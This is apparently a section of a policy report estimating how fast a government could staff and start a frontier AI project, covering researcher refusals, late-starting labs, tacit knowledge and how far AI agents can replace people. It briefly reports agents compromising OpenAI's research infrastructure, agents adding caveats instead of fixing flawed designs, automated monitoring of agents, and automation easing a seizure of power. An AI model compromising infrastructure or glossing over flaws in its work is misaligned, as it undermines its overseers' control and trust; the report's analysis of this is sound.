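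Distrust of the government makes refusal more likely. In a survey by Zhang and colleagues, researchers in the United States rated their trust in the American military to handle AI in the public interest at 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 3. The public's rating was 1.56. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic can hardly have raised researchers' trust. Those who distrust the government can easily refuse, at least in the United States, because they can find jobs elsewhere.

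As a rough guess, a company might lose 1 to 5 per cent of its core team under a contract that left its staff and usage limits in place. It might lose 10 to 30 per cent in a peacetime takeover, and could lose more if the takeover had an openly offensive purpose. These losses would be on top of those from vetting. Under the graded access rule in the earlier example, 248 of 300 people could stay. If 10 per cent of those refused, about 223 would remain, which is more than the 177 needed. If 30 per cent refused, about 174 would remain, slightly too few even before considering which roles they filled. A citizens-only rule would leave 162, too few before anyone refused. Some of the people who refuse would have failed the checks anyway, so the combined loss might be a little smaller.

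## How long a new team takes to reach the frontier

A state project that keeps enough of a company's team can go straight to the next training run, but one that loses too many people or starts from nothing has to build a team from people who have never worked together. Several AI companies have built such teams since 2023. Those that succeeded took 9 to 25 months to release a model near the frontier, depending on the company and how the time is counted. Their record suggests that a new state laboratory would need about 6 to 16 months before its first serious training run, compared with 1 to 6 months if the state took over an existing lab.

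### Companies that started late

Companies choose which test results to publish, so comparing their models requires a measure they don't control. The table uses Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. For scale, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. The table counts a model as near the frontier if it scored within four points of the best model then available. The table also includes Microsoft's in-house team, which was well funded but did not get near the frontier in its first 17 months. Founding dates and team sizes come from company announcements and press reports.

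| Team | Start | Early team | Computing power | First model | First model near the frontier | Points behind the best | Months from start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | March 2023 | 12 founders | About 20,000 H100 chips for Grok-2, according to Elon Musk | Grok-1, November 2023 | Grok-2, August 2024 | 0 | 17 (25) |
| DeepSeek | July 2023 | More than 80 authors on a January 2024 paper | About 10,000 older A100 chips, bought before it was founded | DeepSeek Coder, November 2023 | R1, January 2025 | 3.0 | 18 |
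| Mistral | April 2023 | 3 founders, and 18 authors on an October 2023 paper | About as much computation for Mistral Large 2 as for GPT-4 | Mistral 7B, September 2023 | Mistral Large 2, July 2024 | 1.2 | 15 (never) |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | June 2025 | 11 named recruits, more than 50 by August | Equivalent of about a million H100s at the end of 2025 | Muse Spark, April 2026 | Muse Spark, April 2026 | 2.6 | 9 |
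| Microsoft's in-house team | March 2024 | Most of a start-up's 70 or so staff | About 15,000 H100s for its first model | MAI-1-preview, August 2025 | None by August 2025 | Not scored | More than 17 |

The figures in brackets count each model only from the date of the version Epoch AI tested. For Grok-2 and Mistral Large 2, that version was later than the one first released, and the companies may have improved the models in between. On this count, Mistral never came within four points of the leader, and xAI first did so in April 2025 with Grok-3 mini, a smaller version of Grok 3. The scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI's range for Muse Spark, about 151 to 164, is much wider than the gap between Muse Spark and the best model of the time.

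Timing helped the companies founded in 2023. The best score rose only from 126 to 130 between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and June 2024, so a new company could spend a year catching up and find that the frontier had barely moved. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Since then, the best score has risen by 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, Muse Spark's gap of 2.6 points is about two months. Meta took less time than the others, even though the frontier was advancing faster while it caught up.

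xAI recruited volunteers from Google, OpenAI and other leading laboratories, and for much of its first two years it was short of chips. Musk said in April 2024 that the shortage was holding up Grok-2. The company then built a cluster of 100,000 chips in Memphis, in 122 days by its own account. Its 17 or 25 months therefore include time that the team spent waiting for hardware, and a team with a cluster ready for it might have been faster.

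xAI's later models suggest that a team with enough chips can afford to be inefficient. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3, announced in February 2025, took a hundred times as much computation as DeepSeek's R1, released a month earlier. The two models score within a point of each other. The comparison flatters DeepSeek, because R1 is a reasoning model and the version of Grok 3 that Epoch AI tested is not. But a crash programme could accept even a large amount of waste if it saved the months a team would otherwise spend on refining its methods.

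DeepSeek took 18 months to produce R1, but it had a head start. Its parent company, High-Flyer, had run large clusters for years and already owned the chips. DeepSeek also had a strong hint about what to try, since OpenAI had shown four months before R1 that reasoning models worked. DeepSeek is still the best evidence that a new laboratory can do without veterans of the American companies, because its team included many recent graduates.

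Mistral's three founders had worked on large language models at Meta and Google DeepMind, and they released a model within five months. The company then fell behind, and Mistral Medium 3, from May 2025, scores about 12 points below the best model of the time. Mistral had far fewer chips than its American rivals, so its decline is probably weak evidence about the quality of its staff. Mistral's history does show that a small, experienced team can reach the frontier when it is moving slowly but fail to keep up later.

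In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection AI, a start-up that had raised about $1.5 billion and trained several language models, so its team already knew each other. Microsoft released its first large in-house text model 17 months later. LMArena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer, ranked it 13th. This is weak evidence of how fast the team could have worked, because Microsoft had little reason to hurry. Its contract with OpenAI limited the size of model it could train until autumn 2025, and it could use OpenAI's models in the meantime.

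### Meta's restart in 2025

Meta's laboratory is the closest of these cases to a crash programme, because the company had a huge cluster and would pay almost anything to save time. It had also been near the frontier before. The largest Llama 3.1 model, from July 2024, scores about one point below the best model of that month. Llama 4 Maverick, from April 2025, scores 12 points below. Maverick used only about a seventeenth as much computation as the largest Llama 3.1, so Meta's staff were not solely to blame. But the company never released the much larger model it had planned to follow Maverick.

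In June 2025 Mark Zuckerberg announced Meta Superintelligence Labs and put Alexandr Wang in charge (The Next Web, *Meta's Muse Spark is here*, 2026). Meta had just spent $14.3 billion on a 49 per cent stake in Wang's company, Scale AI. Meta hired researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic with some of the largest pay offers the industry had seen.

Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) describes how the new team spent nine months rebuilding Meta's pre-training software and methods, including the model design and data selection. The team fitted a scaling law to small models and concluded that its new methods could match Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the computation. This is the company's own claim, but Epoch AI scored Muse Spark at 155 and Maverick at 133, which makes it plausible that the methods had improved a great deal.

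Zuckerberg and Wang's rebuilding of the organisation was disruptive, and Fortune (2026) reported that it left staff feeling "whiplashed". In October 2025 Meta cut about 600 jobs from the laboratory, and in March 2026, with Muse Spark still in development, it set up another AI engineering group under a different executive. Many people saw this as Zuckerberg hedging his bets, according to Fortune (2026). The model still arrived within nine months, and it is not known how much sooner it would have been finished without the disruption.

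Nine months is probably close to the fastest a largely new team can manage, because Meta had much that a new state laboratory would lack. It already had data centres, offices, years of collected data and thousands of engineers who knew its systems, and everyone who joined the new team had chosen to. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts the computing power of Meta's laboratory at the end of 2025 at the equivalent of 996,000 H100 chips, with a range from 606,000 to 1.6 million.

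Meta acknowledged that Muse Spark also had gaps in coding and in long autonomous tasks, both of which would matter to a state project trying to automate AI research. On a separate index published in July, Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) gave an improved version, Muse Spark 1.1, a score of 51. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released the same week, scored 59.

### Why experienced people are slow at first

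Researchers who change employers leave behind their old laboratory's training software, cleaned data and records of failed experiments. They may remember that a certain setting made large models unstable, but not the exact value that fixed it. A crash programme could assign many engineers to rewrite the software, but the team would still have to find the faults in the new version, some of which appear only when thousands of chips are running together.

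Other lost knowledge is harder to replace because nobody wrote it down. Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn by doing and from colleagues but can't fully put into words, such as how to ride a bicycle. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi looked for it in nuclear weapons design in a 1995 study (reprinted with light editing in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, 1996). They interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of American weapons laboratories, compared their accounts with the wartime history of Los Alamos, and examined how long other countries took to build a bomb.

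The designers used computer programs of up to a million lines to predict how a weapon would behave, but they did not trust them completely. A prediction within 25 per cent of the measured yield counted as "pretty good". Experienced designers had to judge which parts of a program to believe and what a small change in materials might do. One tried to write this knowledge down in a classified textbook but gave up. Interviewees thought that a new designer, even one with the right physics background, took five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. In the late 1980s the United States had only about 50 to 70 good designers.

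Much of this judgement was collective. Senior designers taught younger ones in person, and colleagues reviewed every design at length, often harshly, before it went into production. A new AI team has to develop similar shared judgement. If the error jumps during a long training run, one researcher may want to stop the run while another wants to wait. They need to know how far to trust each other, which they can learn only by working together.

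A new team can have the documents it needs and still lack experience, as the Livermore laboratory in California did. The American government founded it in September 1952 as a second nuclear weapons laboratory. Staff with the right clearance could read Los Alamos's diagrams and data, but few of them had designed a weapon, and the two laboratories were on bad terms. Livermore's first two tests, in spring 1953, failed badly, and the first left its tower standing. Its first hydrogen bomb produced less than a tenth of the expected yield. The laboratory had its first success in March 1955, 30 months after it opened.

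Britain took five years to copy the American plutonium bomb, longer than the original work had taken, even though more than twenty British scientists had worked at Los Alamos. After the war, they wrote a manual from memory to guide the project. They could list the bomb's components, but nobody knew how to make a crucible that molten plutonium would not corrode. Shortages of fissile material and competition with other departments for skilled staff also account for some of that time.

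MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge limits to their argument. They note that the designers had a motive to stress human judgement, because many of them were resisting a ban on nuclear tests. Livermore failed partly because it chose to try unusual designs. Other countries' first tests all seem to have succeeded, which is awkward for a theory that bomb-making depends on local skill. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, their newspaper summary of the study, they also accept that people willing to take shortcuts might build a crude device reasonably quickly.

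AI researchers should learn faster than bomb designers did. A weapons laboratory could run only a limited number of nuclear tests, whereas an AI team can run small experiments every day and see the results within hours or days. Few people would say it takes five years to become useful in a field where large language models are only a few years older than that. But long training runs are expensive and rare, like nuclear tests, so the judgement needed to lead one probably develops more slowly than other skills.

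Tacit knowledge also moves with the people who have it. The Soviet team had a description of the American bomb but nobody who had helped to build it, and most of Livermore's staff were new to the work. A state project that hired people who had led training runs would have the experience those teams lacked. On this theory, a government should expect to gain more from recruiting a small group of colleagues together than from stealing a company's code.

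### How quickly the knowledge spreads

The main reason to expect a new laboratory to be fast is that AI companies struggle to keep their methods secret. Researchers talk, change jobs and work out from public hints what rivals have done. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives two examples. A small group of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release, using limited public information. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, several companies followed within months, sometimes with a fraction of the computation.

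Both examples suggest that a good team moves faster once it knows something can be done. MacKenzie and Spinardi concede the same point about nuclear weapons, where people in later programmes knew from earlier ones how hard the task would be. A state project would have this advantage when reproducing what companies have already released, but not when trying to go beyond it.

A new laboratory could also start from other people's models. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best models with freely downloadable weights have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. A state team could download one of these open models and practise post-training on it while engineers prepared the software for the long training run. It could also train its own model on answers from a stronger one, a method called distillation. Epoch AI thinks, based on patchy evidence, that distillation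 may cut the computation needed severalfold.

Copying an existing model by training on its outputs, known as distillation, has limits. DeepSeek's R1 scored 71.5 per cent on a hard science test, but of the smaller models that researchers trained from it, the largest scored 62 per cent and the smallest 34. Distillation also works less well for skills that a model has to learn by trial and error, so a team still has to build practice tasks and run reinforcement learning. Companies can also withhold their strongest models from the public, and a model that only imitates others is unlikely to give a state a decisive lead.

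The way Chinese companies use computation is good evidence that a team still has to learn things for itself. MiniMax and Zhipu can read the same papers as everyone else and hire people from other laboratories, yet they use much more computation on experiments than on final training runs. If published methods were enough, they could skip most of those experiments.

Epoch AI doubts that copying can make up for having a tenth of a rival's chips, but a state project with a large cluster would not have that handicap. For such a project, the important question is how many months copying saves. The companies in the table all had access to published methods, and most had staff from leading laboratories, so the 9 to 25 months they took already reflect any time saved by these advantages, and subtracting more would count it twice.

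### A new laboratory or a takeover

A lab takeover avoids most of this delay, provided enough people stay. No government has taken over a frontier laboratory, but companies have reorganised, bought and disrupted several.

In April 2023 Google merged its two main AI groups, Google Brain and DeepMind. It announced Gemini 1.5 Pro ten months later, and a version from May 2024 scores about the same as OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo from April. Both groups already had staff, chips and large models, so ten months is slow compared with Meta's nine. The merged group had to agree on one set of methods, as Aschenbrenner's merger of several companies would have to on a larger scale. Google was not putting speed above everything else, though, and it released other models along the way.

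Established laboratories can continue their work after losing senior people. OpenAI's chief technology officer, chief research officer and a vice president of research all announced their departures on the same day in September 2024. In December the company released the full version of its reasoning model o1, which scores six points higher than any earlier model. Much of the work was already finished when they left, so the case shows only that a team can complete a project without them.

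When SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, about half of xAI's 12 founders had left or were leaving. Five months later the company released Grok 4.5, which scored 54 on Artificial Analysis' index, five points behind GPT-5.6 Sol. Musk controlled both companies, so the sale did not move staff to an employer they might object to. A government would find it harder to keep people, for the reasons given in the last section.

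The estimates below combine these cases with the earlier evidence on recruitment and vetting. All figures are in months and are judgements rather than measurements.

| Step | Lab takeover | New laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering and admitting the team | 0–3 | 1–6 |
| Preparing training software and data | 0–1 | 3–6 |
| Small experiments and trial runs | 1–2 | 2–4 |
| **Start-up time** | **1–6** | **6–16** |
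| Long training run, post-training and testing | 4–6 | 4–6 |
| **Decision to near-frontier model** | **5–12** | **10–22** |

Both columns assume that a large cluster is ready on the first day, that no court stops the project, and that staff use an existing site. The takeover column also assumes that the company keeps enough people in each role, including those who lead the long training run. The new laboratory column assumes that the laboratory recruits a core team with experience of large runs and writes most of its own software. The table uses Epoch AI's illustrative figure of three months for the long run.

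The companies that started late fit the second column fairly well. Meta's nine months are just below the range, which makes sense for a team that inherited so much. If Muse Spark's long training run and the work after it also took four to six months, Meta must have begun that run three to five months after announcing the laboratory. Mistral, DeepSeek and xAI fall inside the range on the looser count. On the stricter count, xAI's 25 months are a little above it, but the company lacked enough chips for part of that time.

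Adding up the steps probably overstates how long a new laboratory needs, because engineers can start on the software while recruiters are still hiring, and small experiments can run before the data is complete. If half of the software work overlapped with recruitment, start-up time would fall to roughly 5 to 13 months. Overlap would save less time in a takeover, because the company will have done most of the work before the government arrives. If the company were about to start a large training run, the government could let it go ahead and lose almost no time.

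A takeover would be slower than this if most of the people able to lead a run left. The project would then have to recruit replacements, which could take one to six months, and give them time to learn unfamiliar software. Start-up would then take perhaps 4 to 12 months, close to the range for a new laboratory. The company would still have its code, data and records of past runs, so a new laboratory would be faster only if most of the people who left refused to work at the old company but were willing to join a new one.

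## How far AI systems can replace missing researchers

A project that kept or recruited too few people might fill some vacancies with AI agents, models that write and run code and carry out long tasks with little help. At the leading companies, agents already write most of the code and run many of the experiments. Judging by evidence from 2026, agents might let a state project start with about 40 per cent fewer people. They could not replace the people who lead training runs, who are the hardest to find.

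### What the companies report

*When AI builds itself* reports that Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The figure is the share of lines added to production code that Anthropic can trace to Claude. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90 per cent or more, including scripts and experimental code. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic thinks this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines and ignores their quality.

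The amount of code AI writes is a poor guide to staffing, since engineers also decide what a program should do and check that it works. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes a later measure that is a better guide. Anthropic reviewed internal messages and documents to rate its research and development on a six-level scale designed by Epoch AI. At the second-highest level, "leads", the AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. At the highest level the AI works without supervision, and none of Anthropic's work had reached it.

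OpenAI announced in September that it had an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, agents in its research organisation ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked. This figure measures running time, so it doesn't mean that agents did three times as much work as the staff. Of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours, more than half needed someone to step in at least once.

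The most useful finding for a state project may be that agents are good at fixing research infrastructure, especially if the project is short of distributed-systems engineers. OpenAI's researchers now ask other teams for technical help less often, and one team has stopped holding help sessions. When a routine upgrade at Anthropic began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the cluster, and it found the setting responsible in about two hours. Finding it would normally have taken two to three days.

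The effect of all this on a whole team's speed is harder to estimate. In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 of its research staff how much more they produced with its Mythos Preview model than they would without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much. If that were right, 75 people could do the work of 300. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI capabilities, had already criticised a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample and the framing of its questions.

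Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that researchers working about five times faster would be enough to double the overall pace of AI progress. Anthropic estimated that doubling it would take a productivity gain about ten times the one it observed. If the post's guess is right, a real fourfold gain would already have brought the company close to doubling its pace, so either the staff overestimated their gains or Anthropic underestimates what such gains would do.

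### Research without a fixed score

Agents do best when someone has already defined success. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. By April 2026, Mythos Preview had made the code run about 52 times as fast, while a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. In another project, agents worked on how a weaker model could supervise a stronger one. They closed 97 per cent of the gap between the worst and best expected results, compared with 23 per cent for two researchers working for about a week. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

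In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents without a scoring rule. They gave the agents the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to the NeurIPS conference but were not yet public, so the agents could not look up the answers. The agents used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing for each question. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as they would any submission.

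The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the graders rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed sensible ideas but dismissed them after tests on small or artificial datasets. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. When AI reviewers pointed out faults in the research design, the agents added caveats to the text and kept the same approach. They spent less than half their model budget and stopped hours early, although the papers did not meet the agents' own standard.

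Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written what they were reading. The graders may also have preferred their own way of answering the question. But when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one test with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, nearly all the same failures appeared. More capable models have come out since, but *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) notes that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced staff can complete in hours or days.

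These weaknesses would probably do less harm at the start of a state project than later. A team trying to catch up mostly rebuilds software and repeats methods that others have shown to work, and it can measure its progress. Going beyond the existing frontier and leading the long training run both take more of the judgement that the agents lacked.

Anthropic has some evidence that this judgement is improving. It collected 129 moments when its researchers had chosen a poor next step and asked several models what they would have done instead. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's in 64 per cent of cases. In 127 other cases, where the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. A run leader could get a useful second opinion from such a model, but would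 still have to know when to ignore it.

### Whether progress still depends on people

If AI systems could keep accelerating AI research by themselves, a shortage of researchers would soon stop mattering. AI systems have long helped to build their successors. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls an acceleration self-sustaining only if AI systems can speed up progress without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training computation. Citing this work, Chan and colleagues judge that the gains so far have not reached that threshold, but that newer systems are probably getting close.

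AI agents could reduce the number of staff a state project needs without producing a self-sustaining acceleration. Agents that halved the work of preparing data, for example, would help even if their contribution never grew. But unless the acceleration is self-sustaining, a government can't assume that a project short of people will catch up by itself.

Chan and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, expect much more automation within a few years. They cite some tentative extrapolations in which AI systems complete months-long research projects by mid-2028, and OpenAI wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If AI systems reached the level of human experts at today's running costs, one company's chips could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. But a three-month training run would still take about three months, regardless of the number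 of researchers.

Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, gives reasons to expect people to remain necessary for longer. In his model, a task consists of *E* decisions, and people have to settle the share *ν* that is new to the agent. They also spend time checking the agent's work, correcting it and dividing up the task, at costs of *c<sub>v</sub>*, *c<sub>c</sub>* and *c<sub>d</sub>* per decision. Total human effort is then

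*H* = (*ν* + *c<sub>v</sub>* + *c<sub>c</sub>* + *c<sub>d</sub>*) × *E*.

Better agents reduce the human effort needed per decision, but a task twice as long still takes twice the human effort. In Liang's simulations where 30 per cent of decisions were new, a more capable agent cut human effort per decision by 57 per cent. Small errors also add up, so an agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time has only a 37 per cent chance of completing a hundred steps without a mistake.

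Most of this result follows from Liang's assumptions, as he acknowledges, and it might not apply to an agent that learned during a task. The model is still a reasonable guide to where a project could manage with fewer people. The reduction could be largest for routine work that a computer can check, and smallest for new work whose results need an expert to judge.

### Running a laboratory without its staff

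In June 2026, Washington ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals away from two of its models, which raised the question of whether a government could do without the researchers. The economist Tyler Cowen responded by listing limits on the government's power over AI companies in *Sometimes it is hard to solve for the equilibrium*, published on Marginal Revolution. He wrote that the government needed the companies to stay in business and to sell their shares successfully. He thought the order would make it much harder for them to recruit foreigners, who are a significant share of their best staff. He also wrote that the government could not nationalise the companies and then run them effectively, though he did not explain why.

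Andrew Curran, who comments on AI developments, replied that automated researchers would let the state run the laboratories without their staff. If he is right, threatening to resign en masse after a takeover would give researchers little leverage.

Curran's argument doesn't hold for the systems of 2026. Even when Claude led a piece of work, an Anthropic employee who understood the work supervised it. If those employees left, their replacements would have to judge results from software they had never used. Agents also need watching because they can compromise a project's infrastructure. On 20 July OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training because it had discovered that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. A project with few experienced people would find it harder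 to notice and recover from such a problem.

Cowen's claim is also a smaller obstacle than it seems, because running a company well is harder than finishing one model. A government might lose a company's customers, investors and many of its sales staff and still complete a training run.

If OpenAI meets its target, Curran could be right within two years. Researchers who object to a state project can now slow it by leaving. Chan and colleagues warn that, in the longer run, automating important state functions could reduce the number of people whose cooperation is needed to seize power.

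### The companies hold the best models

A government needs good models to replace researchers with AI, and the strongest ones belong to the companies whose staff it is trying to replace. Taking over a lab would immediately give the state the company's unreleased models and the tools for supervising them. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform in August, according to Mint. Automated monitors flagged roughly 100,000 records of their activity a week for further automated review, and people had to look at only about 50 of the most serious cases.

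A new laboratory would have to ask for access, and an ordinary subscription might not be enough. Cowen noted that the public version of Mythos already restricted questions about improving AI, "rather strictly in fact". The government would therefore need a special agreement with a company that might not want to help a state competitor, or might insist on limits like those Anthropic defended against the Pentagon. Keeping a copy of the weights on government computers would protect the project from losing access later, but it would soon be out of date.

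The alternative is to download an open model, but Epoch AI estimates that these trail the best closed models by four months. Claude went from leading almost none of Anthropic's research to leading a quarter of it in six months. If better models were the main reason, a model four months behind could be much less useful. A Chinese project might have to accept some of this disadvantage because it could not rely on access to the best American models.

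The project could afford AI help for its researchers. In mid-August, the median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at public prices, and the heaviest tenth each used more than $7,000. Even at the higher figure, AI for a team of 300 would cost about $2 million a day, although the chips running the agents would not be available for training.

### Which jobs still need people

The table uses the invented project from earlier, which could start with 177 people in the right roles. That figure did not account for AI agents. The last column is a guess at how many people the project would need if it had agents as good as those inside the leading companies.

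| Role | Work agents can take on | Work left to people | Minimum without agents | Minimum with agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders of the training run | Watching measurements, suggesting causes of trouble | Choosing the design, deciding when to stop or go back | 12 | 12 |
| Distributed-systems engineers | Writing code, tracing most faults | Unusual failures, approving risky changes | 40 | 25 |
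| Reinforcement learning and other post-training | Building practice tasks, running experiments | Deciding what to reward, spotting models that cheat | 45 | 30 |
| Data and small experiments | Cleaning data, running well-defined tests | Choosing the tests and judging the results | 60 | 25 |
| Evaluation and hardware | Running tests, reading fault reports | Judging dangerous behaviour, physical repairs | 20 | 15 |
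| Total | | | 177 | 107 |

AI agents reduce the number of staff needed most in data work and small experiments, where people were already easiest to find. If the project admits only citizens, 162 of the original 300 people remain, as in the earlier example. If the losses fall evenly across roles, that leaves about 11 leaders, 32 systems engineers, 38 post-training staff, 59 data staff and 22 people in evaluation and hardware. That is too few people in every role except evaluation and hardware if the project doesn't use agents, but with agents it is short only one leader.

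## Whether people or chips set the starting date

A state frontier project needs a working team and a large enough cluster before it can begin its first serious training run. A government can pursue both at once, so the starting date depends on whichever takes longer. On the rough estimates below, that is the team in the United States and in a rich state with few experts, and the chips in China. If a government insisted on a cluster far larger than any company owns, chips would set the date almost anywhere.

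### The schedule

With every term in months, start-up time is

*S* = max(*C*, *T*), where *T* = *A* + *R* + *V* + *P* − *O*.

Here "max" means the larger of the two. *C* is the chip delay, the time from the government's decision until the project can use a large enough cluster with power and cooling. *T* is the team delay, which depends on five terms:

- *A*, authority: getting the legal power, the contract and the money.
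- *R*, recruitment: persuading or ordering people to join.
- *V*, vetting: checking them before they see secret work.
- *P*, preparation: getting the software and data ready, then running small experiments and trial runs.
- *O*, overlap: months that the sum would otherwise count twice, because two steps ran side by side. If recruitment takes four months and vetting two, but officials vet each recruit as soon as he accepts, the two steps might take five months together, and *O* is 1.

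The longer delay is the binding constraint, so shortening the other one gains nothing.

The formula is a little too optimistic. A team can't run small experiments without any chips, so it has to borrow some while it waits for the large cluster. Some faults in a new cluster appear only once the team starts using it, which adds a few weeks even if everyone is ready. Uncertainty about the delays also makes the average start later. Suppose the delays for people and chips are each equally likely to be four or eight months, and neither affects the other. Each averages six months, but the project starts after four only if both delays are four months, which happens a quarter of the time. Otherwise it starts after eight, so the average is seven months.

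### How long it takes to get chips

*How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025), written for Epoch AI, estimates what the United States could build if it spent about $244 billion a year on AI, the same share of its income as it spent on NASA at the peak of the Apollo programme. Berg and Ho calculated how much computation the money would buy, then checked the answer by projecting Nvidia's sales to American companies, which implied a stock of chips equivalent to 27 million H100s. They concluded that by the end of 2027, about 30 months after they wrote, the country could carry out a training run of 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> operations, 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's.

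Those chips would draw 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. Power plants of more than three gigawatts have usually taken about five years to build. But power companies already planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity in 2027. Berg and Ho think the government could direct enough of it to the project by using the Defense Production Act to give its orders priority. They expect chips to be a tighter limit than power for a while.

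Berg and Ho assume ample money and political support, but warn that a war over Taiwan could interrupt the chip supply. They also point out that a team can't safely jump to a training run hundreds of times larger than any before it. It must first do experiments and trial runs at increasing sizes, which take time however many chips it has. They suggest this may be partly why GPT-4.5 took OpenAI longer, and far more human effort, than the company expected.

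A first serious run would need only tens of thousands of chips, not 27 million. The largest companies already have many more than it would need. After taking over a company, the government could use its cluster once staff had moved customers' work off it, which might take up to three months. For a new cluster, Berg and Ho note that xAI built Colossus in just over four months, but that 16 months for a similar project would normally count as very impressive. The government could also pool the computers of several companies, which alone would give the largest project four or five times as much computing power and bring its growth forward by about a year.

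China's chip delay is harder to estimate. Since 19 November 2026 an American rule has required a licence for certain overseas data centres that rent large amounts of advanced computing to Chinese companies. Some existing suppliers have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows Chinese technology, told VOA that Chinese chipmakers still struggle to supply enough training capacity. He called 2027 "a critical year" for learning whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs at close to the performance of leading Western developers.

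Beijing could order companies to hand over the Nvidia and Huawei chips they already have in the country. That might take only three months, but the resulting cluster would be smaller than the leading American ones. Matching those could take two years. The table below uses twelve months, mainly because it is roughly midway between the two.

### Four cases

The delays for people in the table are based on the earlier estimates for a takeover and a new laboratory, plus time for the government to obtain authority, which those estimates assumed it already had. All figures are judgements, given in months, with plausible ranges in brackets.

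| Case | *A* | *R* | *V* | *P* | *O* | Team delay *T* | Chip delay *C* | Start-up time *S* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States takes over a laboratory | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | **5** (1–12) | 1 (0–3) | 5 |
| United States builds a new laboratory | 2 | 4 | 2 | 7 | 3 | **12** (6–19) | 8 (4–16) | 12 |
| China merges its firms' teams | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 6 (3–10) | **12** (3–24) | 12 |
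| Rich state with chips but few experts | 1 | 8 | 2 | 9 | 4 | **16** (9–24) | 1 (0–3) | 16 |

In the American takeover, the work of lawyers and officials takes two of the five months. Two months is realistic if the company agrees to a contract. If it refuses, the government needs an act of Congress, and *A* could easily exceed all the other steps together, in which case the people delay would have little to do with a shortage of researchers.

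For a new American laboratory, the ranges for people and chips overlap so much that the result is close to a toss-up.

China can recruit quickly, but a merged team would have to reconcile up to six training systems. The table therefore allows five months for preparation, compared with two in the American takeover.

The rich state could be a Gulf monarchy with a large data centre. It would have to recruit nearly all its experts from abroad. China could stop its own citizens from leaving, and American export rules could prevent recruits from bringing controlled technology with them. Preparation would also be slow, because each experienced recruit would have many beginners to teach.

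### What would change the result

The next table changes one assumption at a time and leaves the rest as they were.

| Case | Changed assumption | Team delay | Chip delay | Start-up time | Sets the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US takeover | Most run leaders leave, which adds five months | 10 | 1 | 10 | Team, as before |
| US takeover | Project waits 16 months for a new cluster | 5 | 16 | 16 | Chips |
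| US new laboratory | Government takes over an existing cluster | 12 | 1 | 12 | Team, as before |
| US new laboratory | AI agents halve preparation | 8.5 | 8 | 8.5 | Team, barely |
| US new laboratory | New cluster takes 16 months | 12 | 16 | 16 | Chips |
| China | Project accepts the chips already in the country | 6 | 3 | 6 | Team |
| China | Merging the teams doubles preparation | 11 | 12 | 12 | Chips, barely |
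| Rich state | It hires an intact team in two months | 10 | 1 | 10 | Team, as before |
| Rich state | Washington cuts off its chips for two years | 16 | 24 | 24 | Chips |

Most of the reversals depend on how large a cluster the government thinks it needs. If it refused to start without Berg and Ho's 27 million chips, it would wait about 30 months, longer than any of the team delays in the table. But it would have little reason to wait, because it could start training on the computers it had, learn from that run, and move to a larger cluster later. Berg and Ho's warning about trial runs suggests that it would have to do something like this anyway.

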